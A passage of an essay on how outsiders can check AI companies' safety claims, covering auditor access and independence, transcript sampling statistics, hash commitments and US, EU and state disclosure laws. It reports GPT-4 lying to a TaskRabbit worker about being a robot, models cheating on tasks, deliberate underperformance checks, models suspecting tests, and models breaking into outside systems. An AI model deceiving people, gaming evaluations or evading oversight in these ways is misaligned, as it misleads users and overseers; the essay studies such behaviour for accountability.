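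A two-week test in which METR assumed OpenAI's statements were true would belong at or near the bottom of this scale. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic went considerably deeper, but would still fall far short of level 4 because METR lacked unrestricted access to the company's systems. Writers could easily repeat the level along with an audit's conclusion, which would remind readers how much the auditor had taken on trust.

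Brundage and colleagues list technical readiness for the highest levels among the work that remains. Deeper access also means that a company's secrets could be stolen from its auditor. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but companies can reasonably ask how well an auditor protects what it learns.

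Access also cannot make up for vague claims or poor measurement. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Financial auditors can compare a company's accounts with established standards, but AI companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that someone could cleanly confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. An auditor with complete access would still have to rely on judgement, and Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards from judgements whose basis is hidden.

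Cotra's objection is strongest for broad conclusions, such as "catastrophic risk is low". Auditors can already verify narrower claims. For example, an auditor with the training records could establish what share of episodes exposed the chain of thought to a grader, even without a settled theory of how AI might escape control.

### Who pays the auditor and who lets it in

Companies, auditors and critics agree that auditors should be independent but disagree about what that requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to them. It therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and asks them to publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It wants evaluators who have expertise in testing advanced models, hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and do not depend on it financially.

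In October 2026, shortly after signing a White House accord that included a pledge to use outside auditors or evaluators, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. A wider choice of auditors could make companies' safety claims easier to cross-check, provided that companies do not choose the most lenient ones.

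METR is funded mainly by donations, with a small income from a contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies, and it doesn't charge companies for its assessments. In August 2026 it reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it has little need of company fees. It does use a significant amount of free model access from the companies, both to evaluate their models and for its own research. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't resolve.

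Rules on financial conflicts of interest do not cover friendship or access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants who had lived with or dated the people they audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks similar rules would probably require METR to withdraw from auditing Anthropic.

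Those ties make bias possible but do not show that it has affected METR's findings. People who understand these models well enough to assess them often know people who build them. A larger pool of auditors would help, as would a rule against assigning staff to companies where they have close friends. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. METR itself warned against treating its test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as robust formal oversight, and said it had not designed the Frontier Risk Report to provide robust accountability. A commenter on that report argued that an evaluator needs its relationship with a company more than the company needs the evaluation.

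A contract could reduce this dependence by guaranteeing access for a fixed period and allowing the auditor to announce that a company had ended it early. It could also prohibit either side from ending an audit without public notice. Companies might then be less willing to volunteer, which is partly why auditors have so far accepted restrictions. Some outside readers accept them for the same reason. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post in thezvi's newsletter, Mowshowitz (2026) wanted fewer redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic but preferred a redacted report to none, and suggested that Congress should demand the full version.

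METR's record gives some evidence of its independence. In four reviews of Anthropic's reports between October 2025 and November 2026, it agreed each time that the overall risk was low. That agreement reveals little about METR, because a lenient auditor would have agreed, and so would a strict one if the risk really was low. METR's criticisms are more informative because they were inconvenient for Anthropic, which METR depends on for access. In one review, METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and in another it concluded that the company's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. METR's independence would face a harder test if it concluded that a model was too dangerous to use and Anthropic disagreed.

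## Sample transcripts and other disclosures that would let outsiders check a claim

In March 2023, news sites reported that OpenAI's new model GPT-4 had hired a person through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had poor eyesight. METR, then called ARC Evals and part of the Alignment Research Center, ran the test. The news reports relied on a few lines in OpenAI's system card, but the evaluators later released a much fuller record of the test.

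### The TaskRabbit story

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes the exchange in five short points. The model asks a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, and the worker asks whether it is a robot. The model reasons that it should hide that it is one and make up an excuse, then claims to have a vision impairment. The worker provides the answer. OpenAI also printed this account in its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, so researchers could cite it like any other paper.

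ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* describes how researchers gave GPT-4 the plan of hiring somebody to deal with a CAPTCHA and helped it carry the plan out. A reader without these details could easily suppose that the model did both by itself. The instructions stated that the model could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account for it with 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. They also included a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. The model could not use a web browser, so a researcher carried out the commands it wrote and was fairly forgiving when a command was ambiguous.

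The worker opened the account, but another CAPTCHA blocked the login. GPT-4 then planned to give the puzzle to a second copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. The researcher replaced this reasoning with a statement that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 went back to the worker, who solved one puzzle and, when a second appeared, asked the question about robots. GPT-4's own reasoning led it to lie in reply, without anyone suggesting it, and the worker solved the second puzzle too. By then the CAPTCHA had timed out, and the researcher ended the run.

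The fuller record weakens the evidence that GPT-4 could plan on its own, since the evaluators suggested both hiring a person and going back to him. It also shows that the scheme failed, which readers could not learn from the card. The evidence of deception mostly still stands, although the instructions had given the model a false human name to use.

The short account led some people to overstate what the model did on its own and others to understate it. Vice opened its description of the experiment with the card's first point, which mentions no human help. Futurism wrongly reported that the evaluators had prompted the model not to reveal that it was a robot. They had only prompted it to reason out loud, and it decided to hide this on its own. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, corrects both mistakes. But it leaves out the time-out and concludes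 that GPT-4 was "fully capable" of getting people to do things for it, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from one run.

OpenAI disclosed the example's weaknesses in the system card, which warns that its examples are "cherry picked" and reports ARC's conclusion that the versions of GPT-4 it tested were ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources. ARC Evals had allowed human help to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models. It later tightened its method. In the tests that Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) reported, people stepped in only to get past a model's refusals, never to help it when it was stuck.

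### What a transcript can settle

A transcript lets readers see what the model was asked to do, where people intervened, what happened next and whether it worked. Readers can then disagree with the evaluator's interpretation, which they can't do with a five-point summary. ARC Evals removed the exact wording of its prompts from even the fuller TaskRabbit record, so nobody can repeat the run exactly.

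A transcript does not include the reward that shaped the model in training. If training has taught the model to write harmless-looking reasoning, the transcript will contain just that. A single transcript also does not show how often the model behaves the same way.

How much readers can learn from transcripts about how often a behaviour occurs depends on who chose them and how. One authentic example proves that a behaviour can occur, which refutes a claim that it never does. But a company could publish a hundred examples of good behaviour from a model that misbehaves half the time by leaving out the bad runs. A critic who publishes only bad runs gives readers no better idea of the rate.

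Companies also choose what goes into voluntary incident reports. An August commentary in Fortune (2026) gave OpenAI and Anthropic credit for disclosing that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. But it pointed out that the companies decide which failures matter and what the public should know, and that nothing guarantees further disclosures.

### How many transcripts are enough

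A random sample allows a stronger conclusion. Suppose that a share *p* of all transcripts contains some incident, such as a model lying to its user. The chance that *n* randomly chosen transcripts contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a random sample of 100 transcripts contains no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%. If the true rate were higher, a sample of that size would contain no failures less than 5% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 transcripts with no failures. The size of the whole collection hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

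METR found no sign of deliberate underperformance in 81 transcripts of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If those transcripts were a random sample of the runs that matter, the upper limit on the rate of deliberate underperformance would be about 3.7%. If METR's search caught only 79% of real cases, as its monitor did with artificial ones, the limit would rise to about 4.7%. This is useful evidence against frequent underperformance, but a model that deliberately underperformed in one run out of fifty could easily have passed.

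A single incident doesn't make a sample worthless. With one incident in 3,000 transcripts, the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

The Knight First Amendment Institute has published an argument for regular reports on the harms that AI products cause, on the grounds that companies need to analyse only a small sample of interactions and can automate much of the work. A small sample is enough for harms that are not extremely rare. For example, OpenAI has put the share of ChatGPT users with signs of suicidal planning or intent at 0.15%. To check that figure to within a fifth either way, it would need a random sample of about 64,000 people, fewer than one in ten thousand of its weekly users.

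Very rare behaviour is much harder to rule out. In Redwood Research's hypothetical case, a grader penalised the model for mentioning a dangerous goal in 15 episodes out of a million. Reviewers would need about 200,000 random transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of those episodes. They could not read that many, so they would have to rely on an automated monitor. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless transcripts, they would have to find about three real cases among roughly 2,000 false alarms.

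### Would a hundred samples have caught Anthropic's error?

Critics of Anthropic's accidental training on chains of thought suggested that an easy check, reading 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received, would probably have revealed that some contained the model's reasoning. The chance that 100 random inputs include at least one exposed chain of thought is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, where *p* is the share of inputs that expose one. The table applies this formula to the rates that Anthropic and OpenAI have reported.

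| Share of episodes exposed | Where the figure comes from | Chance of at least one in 100 inputs | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Claude Mythos Preview, first estimate | Over 99.9% | 36 |
| 1.5% | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 78% | About 200 |
| 0.2% | Claude Opus 4.6, August estimate | 18% | About 1,500 |
| 0.01% | Claude Opus 4.6, upper limit for the first error | 1% | About 30,000 |

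The critics were right about the largest error, and would still have been right at Anthropic's revised figure of 5.1%. An afternoon's reading would very probably have exposed that error. The same reading would have missed OpenAI's error about one time in five, and would almost certainly have missed Anthropic's first error.

The calculation assumes that the sample is random across the whole training run. A company that checks its training tasks before the run begins does not yet have such a sample. The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises the fault, but a reader who doesn't know that graders should not see the reasoning has no reason to report it. If readers miss half of the exposed inputs they see, the chance of catching an error at 1.5% falls from 78% to 53%.

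Better sampling can make up for some of this. The error in Mythos Preview's training affected only three kinds of task, so sampling a few inputs from every kind would have found it more efficiently than sampling from the whole run. Opus 4.6's first error fell disproportionately late in training. If every affected episode had been in the last 1% of the run, the rate there would have been up to 1%. At a rate of 1%, a sample of 300 inputs from that part would have had a 95% chance of including an affected episode. Software can also alter just the reasoning in a transcript and test whether the grader's score changes.

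Finding an error takes fewer samples than measuring how often it occurs. If 8 inputs in a sample of 100 were exposed, that would be compatible with a true rate from about 3.5% to 15%.

### Publishing the test and how it was run

Random samples are less useful for claims about what a model can do, since ordinary transcripts rarely show the most it can do. The test itself is the most direct evidence for a capability claim. If a developer publishes the tasks, exact prompts, scoring code, model version and settings, outsiders can rerun the test and look for mistakes in it. They still can't rerun it on an unreleased model, or find out which other tests the developer ran but didn't report.

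A developer that can't publish the whole test can still describe it properly. The STREAM standard sets out what such a description should contain for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Its 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives for different kinds of test, fall into six groups:

- the threat that the test is relevant to, and the results that would rule a dangerous ability in or out
- how the test was built and graded
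- the model version, active safeguards and elicitation
- the scores and their uncertainty
- how people did on the same test, or another point of comparison
- how the developer got from the scores to its conclusion, and what would have changed its mind

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the three analysts normally scored each test separately, then all three settled any disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were at least partly met by at least one. No report met the other seven. Sample questions and details of elicitation were missing, and no report stated what result would overturn its conclusion.

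Companies could improve their disclosures a good deal just by copying one another. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. Google DeepMind's report did no better than 5 of 19 on any test, but it was the only one of the three to give the margin of error for a virology test that all three companies used.

A missing comparison could change a reader's view of how dangerous a model is. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The comparison is imperfect for the virology test because the experts had taken a harder version.

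STREAM measures how well a company reports a test, not whether the conclusion is true. It also leaves out uplift trials and red teaming, which often matter more for biological risk than exam questions do.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) covers more kinds of test and asks outside evaluators to state which claim a test is meant to support, because different claims need different harnesses (the software that gives a model its prompts, tools and memory). Testers should use the strongest credible harness when measuring what a model can do, and the same tasks, scoring and budget when comparing two models. When testing a safeguard, they should use the strongest attack a realistic opponent could manage.

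OpenAI also wants evaluators to explain how they checked for five problems that can distort a score: cheating, refusals, questions the model had already seen, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance. These checks can change a result considerably. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the runs and stopped counting successes that came from cheating. Scores also depend on how much text a model is allowed to use. When Britain's AI Security Institute let models use ten times as much text in its simulated network attacks, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit, so a score from such a test is a lower bound on ability.

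OpenAI wrote in a footnote that its criteria do not settle how to test claims about misalignment or a model's tendencies, so they offer little help with claims about behaviour. They also do not cover claims about training, and they apply to outside evaluators' reports rather than developers' own system cards. OpenAI also asks evaluators to run its models at least once in its own Codex software. That is a sensible minimum, since many customers use Codex, but METR got a much lower estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex than in METR's usual set-up.

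### Committing now and publishing later

A company that can't publish a document yet can still prove later that the document hasn't changed. It runs the document through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two documents that produce the same one. When the company publishes the document, anyone can run it through the same function and compare the result with the earlier string. If the document is short and predictable, such as a yes or a no, the company must add random text before hashing it, or outsiders could hash each possible answer until they found a match.

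In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues posted digital fingerprints of the software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. By 2 November, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard listed 7,349 such fingerprints. Each entry at first gives only the fingerprint and a date. Anthropic adds the severity ratings once it has told the software's maintainers about the flaw, and names the project when the period for fixing the flaw ends.

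A withdrawn entry stays on the list, marked as withdrawn. Otherwise, a company could publish thousands of strings, reveal only the documents that turned out well and delete the rest.

The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes because they come from Anthropic's own records, and a date can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash or first listed it. An outsider who wants to prove when a commitment existed needs an independent copy of the page. A commitment also does not prove that a document is accurate, since a false report will still match its hash.

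Companies could use the same method for other claims. Before testing a model for a dangerous ability, a developer could commit to the test plan and to the score that would count as dangerous, then publish both with the results. Readers would then know that the developer had not moved the threshold after seeing the results.

Commitments also make random sampling harder to cheat. The company hashes each transcript when recording it and publishes one combined hash for the whole set. After that, a public source of random numbers, such as a lottery draw, determines which transcripts an auditor will read. The company can't alter the chosen transcripts undetected, because they would no longer match the published hash. It could still leave transcripts out of the set or falsify them before hashing, so the auditor has to compare the set with other records, such as the training system's episode count.

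Publishing a hash for every transcript would also reveal when and how heavily a company was using its models. The company could avoid this by publishing a hash at fixed intervals, even when there were no new transcripts.

### Letting outsiders choose what to look at

An auditor with confidential access can draw the sample itself and publish only the number of transcripts, how it chose them and how many contained a problem. The public learns the rate without reading anyone's conversations. Readers still have to trust the auditor's count, but they don't have to rely on its general judgement that the risk is low.

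Outside researchers can also test a model in ways that its developer did not think of, but how much they learn depends on their access. When ARC tested GPT-4, it could not train the model further for the task and did not have the released version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. The GPT-4 System Card acknowledged that a reliable judgement would need both. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has given METR and Apollo Research access to its models' reasoning. When Apollo tested GPT-5.5, it told the model that a high score might block the model's release. The model still answered correctly, which would have been reassuring on its own, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it suspected a test.

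The table matches these disclosures to the kinds of claim they can support.

| Kind of claim | Most useful disclosures | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A description of what each grader could read, and a random sample of grader inputs that an auditor draws from a committed log | Whether exposure changed the model |
| Capability | Test code and prompts, human scores, full details of elicitation, and researcher access without safeguards | Whether a better harness would raise the score |
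| Behaviour | Random transcripts with their prompts, and researcher access to raw reasoning | Hidden objectives, and behaviour too rare for the sample |
| Safeguard | The set-up tested, the attackers' skill and budget, every success and failure, and a random sample of logs to confirm that filters were on | Attacks that nobody has tried |

A precise description of what was tested in a safeguard can matter as much as the result. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic revised it to clarify that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system rather than the whole system. A reader of the first version could have believed the whole system had withstood an attack.

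### The costs, and how to reduce them

Rivals can train their own models on a published chain of thought, and even a few thousand good examples may help. This is a strong objection to publishing the raw reasoning of a company's best model, but not to showing it to an auditor. A company could also publish transcripts of routine tasks, or only the passages an evaluator relied on if the auditor confirms that the omitted text does not change their meaning.

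Publishing random samples of ordinary use would expose private conversations, and removing names is often not enough, because people describe their own lives in detail. An auditor could read the sample inside the company's systems and take away only the counts. Companies can avoid most of this privacy problem by sampling safety tests or their own employees' work, although neither shows how the model behaves with customers.

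Some transcripts would help an attacker, so STREAM accepts redaction. When Reed and colleagues scored the reports, they counted a detail as present if the company had withheld it as sensitive and an outside body had vouched for it. Outside vouching works only if a competent outsider has seen the material.

Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing a single example, with dangerous details removed if necessary, because readers can learn a lot from one question while the rest stay private. A developer could also publish old questions when it replaces them. Models that train on published transcripts of safety tests might also become better at recognising when they are being tested.

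### A specimen disclosure

A company could support some claims with a fairly small disclosure. The table gives two invented examples, one for a claim about training and one for a claim about behaviour. Both use a limit of 0.1%, the level Anthropic hopes its new controls will achieve for exposed reasoning.

| | Claim about training | Claim about behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | A grader could read the chain of thought in fewer than 0.1% of Model A's reinforcement-learning episodes. | In fewer than 0.1% of our employees' coding sessions in March, Model A reported running a test that it had not run. |
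| Scope | Every episode, with a list of older models whose outputs the company used in training | Every session from 1 to 31 March, with the model version and the instructions it received |
| Record | The exact text that each grader received | Full transcripts, and the computer's own log of the commands that ran |
| Commitment | A hash of the complete log, published when training ends | A hash of the complete log, published on 1 April |
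| Sample | 3,000 random episodes, plus 300 from the last 1% of training | 3,330 random sessions |
| Check on the readers | The auditor hides altered inputs in the sample and reports how many the readers find. | The auditor hides altered transcripts in the sample and reports how many the readers find. |
| Published | The counts, the sampling method and any known exceptions | The counts, the sampling method and 30 random transcripts with confidential details removed |
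| Shown only to the auditor | Reward code, tasks and the total number of episodes | The remaining transcripts and all raw reasoning |

The behaviour sample is larger because readers are assumed to catch only 90% of false reports. Exposed reasoning is easier to recognise, and software can search for it. A company with a detector like the one OpenAI built could scan every episode and use the sample to check the detector.

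The company and the auditor should agree in advance on how to interpret the result. If the main sample contains no incidents, it supports the claim with 95% confidence. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, readers would expect to find about three incidents and would find seven or more only about 3% of the time, so seven or more would be strong evidence that the claim is false. Any number from one to six is inconclusive, and the auditor should draw a larger sample. They should assess the 300 late episodes separately and look more closely if even one contains an exposed input, because errors late in training may have more effect.

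The 30 published transcripts are far too few to measure the rate, since even if none of them contained a case, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. The public can still use them to see what an ordinary session looks like and to judge whether the auditor's readers apply the definition sensibly.

The first disclosure would not show whether a small amount of exposure had changed the model. To judge that, readers would also need the comparison Redwood Research requested between scores with and without the reasoning. The size of the run matters too, so the auditor should say whether it changes the conclusion, even if the number stays secret. The second disclosure would not cover customers, who may give the model very different work.

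A company that trains frontier models can spare the staff for this work. If a grader input takes two minutes to read and a coding session takes ten, reading the two samples would take about 665 hours, or a little over four weeks for four people. By comparison, METR's small team spent 11 weeks on its assessment of Anthropic's research.

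## Legal duties to publish, to be audited and not to mislead

No law requires an AI company to publish random samples of its training records. But since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish some of their safety evidence, and can penalise them for false statements about catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois will impose similar duties in 2027. The European Union also has binding rules, and six companies have promised the White House to hire outside auditors. How much each rule helps outsiders depends on what a company must disclose, who receives it, who checks it and what the penalty is for a false statement.

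### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Its strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a system card that contains these summaries is enough. The public therefore has no right to the prompts, the transcripts or a list of the tests the company ran. The system cards that Stein-Perlman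 criticised in 2025 for not supporting their conclusions would probably have met the requirement.

The law is stricter about timing. A company must publish the summaries no later than it releases the model, whereas Google published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro after the model was available. A company might still call a release experimental, as Google did, because the law does not count sharing a model with outsiders mainly for evaluation as a release. That defence would be weak for a model that anyone could use for free.

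Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published version. Companies must also assess the risks from models they use internally, but the summaries they send to the state's Office of Emergency Services are kept confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

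Nobody has a routine duty to check any of this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger regulation, but the bill's history supports its point. A draft included in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

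SB 53 forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. The ban is not limited to published documents, so it could cover an assurance a developer gives privately to an auditor. OpenAI gave METR its assurance about training pressure on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, before the law took effect, and updated answers for a newer model in June 2026, after it did.

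A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was also reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerity alone is not a defence. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic published a figure for how often a grader had seen Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning, and the figure proved much too low. Anthropic corrected it without outside pressure, which suggests good faith, and a court might consider the difference immaterial because both shares were so small. Otherwise, the case would depend on whether Anthropic had checked its training carefully enough before it published the first figure, which an outsider could not judge without the company's records.

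Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. According to the Assembly's analysis, late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption. The $1 million maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller frontier developers, but they do not face this penalty.

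### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. Companies do not have to comply with the final version until it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Most of the final text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) matches California's law almost word for word, including the summaries, the permitted redactions, the ban on misleading statements and the good-faith exemption. New York requires a large developer to describe its safety practices "in detail", while California requires only a description, a small difference that may matter in court.

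A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive companies' confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. From 2028, it must publish a yearly summary without company names. DLA Piper (2025) describes a similar yearly report in California that begins in 2027.

These reports will omit much of what outsiders want to know. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or very large financial losses. The main exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. Accidental chain-of-thought grading would not normally qualify.

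A false statement can cost up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026). Members of the public cannot sue under the Act. Large developers must also file a statement that identifies their owners and contacts, but it contains nothing about the safety of their models. The state may charge them $1,000 a day for leaving false information in that filing uncorrected, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

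New York's most useful addition may be the office's power to make rules. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law), the office may consider further reporting or publication requirements. For example, it could ask companies to state how many tests they ran for each danger.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for the most powerful models, including safety testing and incident reporting (AFP report in Aletihad, 2026). These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign, though the Act still binds both companies.

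A company that follows the safety chapter sends the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a model report in which it explains why it considers the risks acceptable and how it tested the model. The report should include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. If a behaviour appears in none of five samples, its true rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Five samples can therefore show the Office what a test looked like, but they are too few to estimate closely how often a model misbehaves.

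The company has to publish only a summary of the report, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the Office may have much better evidence than the public does. Under the code, companies should also use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it.

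Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. If a developer deliberately or carelessly supplies misleading information in reply to a formal request, the fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion, which gives it far more reason to check its answers than California's $1 million penalty does. But this fine applies to what developers tell the regulator and doesn't cover a misleading claim in a blog post, even if policymakers and researchers rely on it.

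### State laws on audits

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits do not begin until 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

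Each year, a large developer must hire an outside auditor to check whether it has complied with its safety framework. A fact sheet by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, says the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. That would give the public more than California's law does, because someone other than the company would judge its compliance.

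But the company writes the framework that the auditor checks. A company could pass with very little testing if it had promised to test for biological risks "where appropriate", but could fail for postponing a specific trial it had promised. An auditor can therefore report full compliance without being convinced by the company's safety claims. METR went further in its reviews of Anthropic by criticising the evidence itself.

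California and Virginia have passed laws about auditors that don't require any developer to hire one. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures from 2026. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene groups to develop standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 only orders a study of how to license auditors, which may lead to a bill in 2027. The coalition supports such laws and advised legislators on them, so its hopes for a thriving audit industry deserve some caution. A register could exclude incompetent auditors, but strict entry rules could also exclude small research groups, which have done much of the best work so far.

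| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a large developer must disclose | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Much the same, with the framework described in detail | Model report with test results and random samples | Framework, summaries and audit results |
| Who receives it | The public; a state office receives summaries on internal use | The public; a state office receives summaries on internal use | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | The public and state officials |
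| Who checks it | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely, though the new office reviews incident reports | The AI Office and, in most cases, outside evaluators | An independent auditor, once a year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No, from January 2027 | Yes, though the code is voluntary | No, from January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

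### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from breaking into other systems
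- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that it was only a start.

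According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the signatories agreed that each company would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. (Stan lists SpaceX among the companies in place of xAI.) No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work. A company could meet the requirement to hire an auditor by signing a contract, before anyone had examined a model.

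The accord also leaves open who may act as an auditor. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai points out that it does not define auditors' qualifications or independence, or set rules for conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and one could hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. The criticism is still sound, because anyone can confirm that these provisions are missing.

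Mascellino writes that the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and mentions no duty to publish their findings. Unless a company chooses to publish more, outsiders may learn only that it has hired an auditor, which they could easily take as evidence that its safety claims are true.

Auditors also need a way to get problems fixed. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. Bogen wants measurement standards, ways to tell the relevant outsiders when checks fail, and a duty to fix the problems that checks reveal. OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would require companies to let outside evaluators into their development process.

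State law could make some of the accord's promises enforceable. If a company promised in its published framework that an independent auditor would test its controls every year, SB 53 would require it to keep that promise. A company that publicly claimed a clean audit after receiving a critical one would also risk breaking the ban on misleading statements.

### What whistleblowers add

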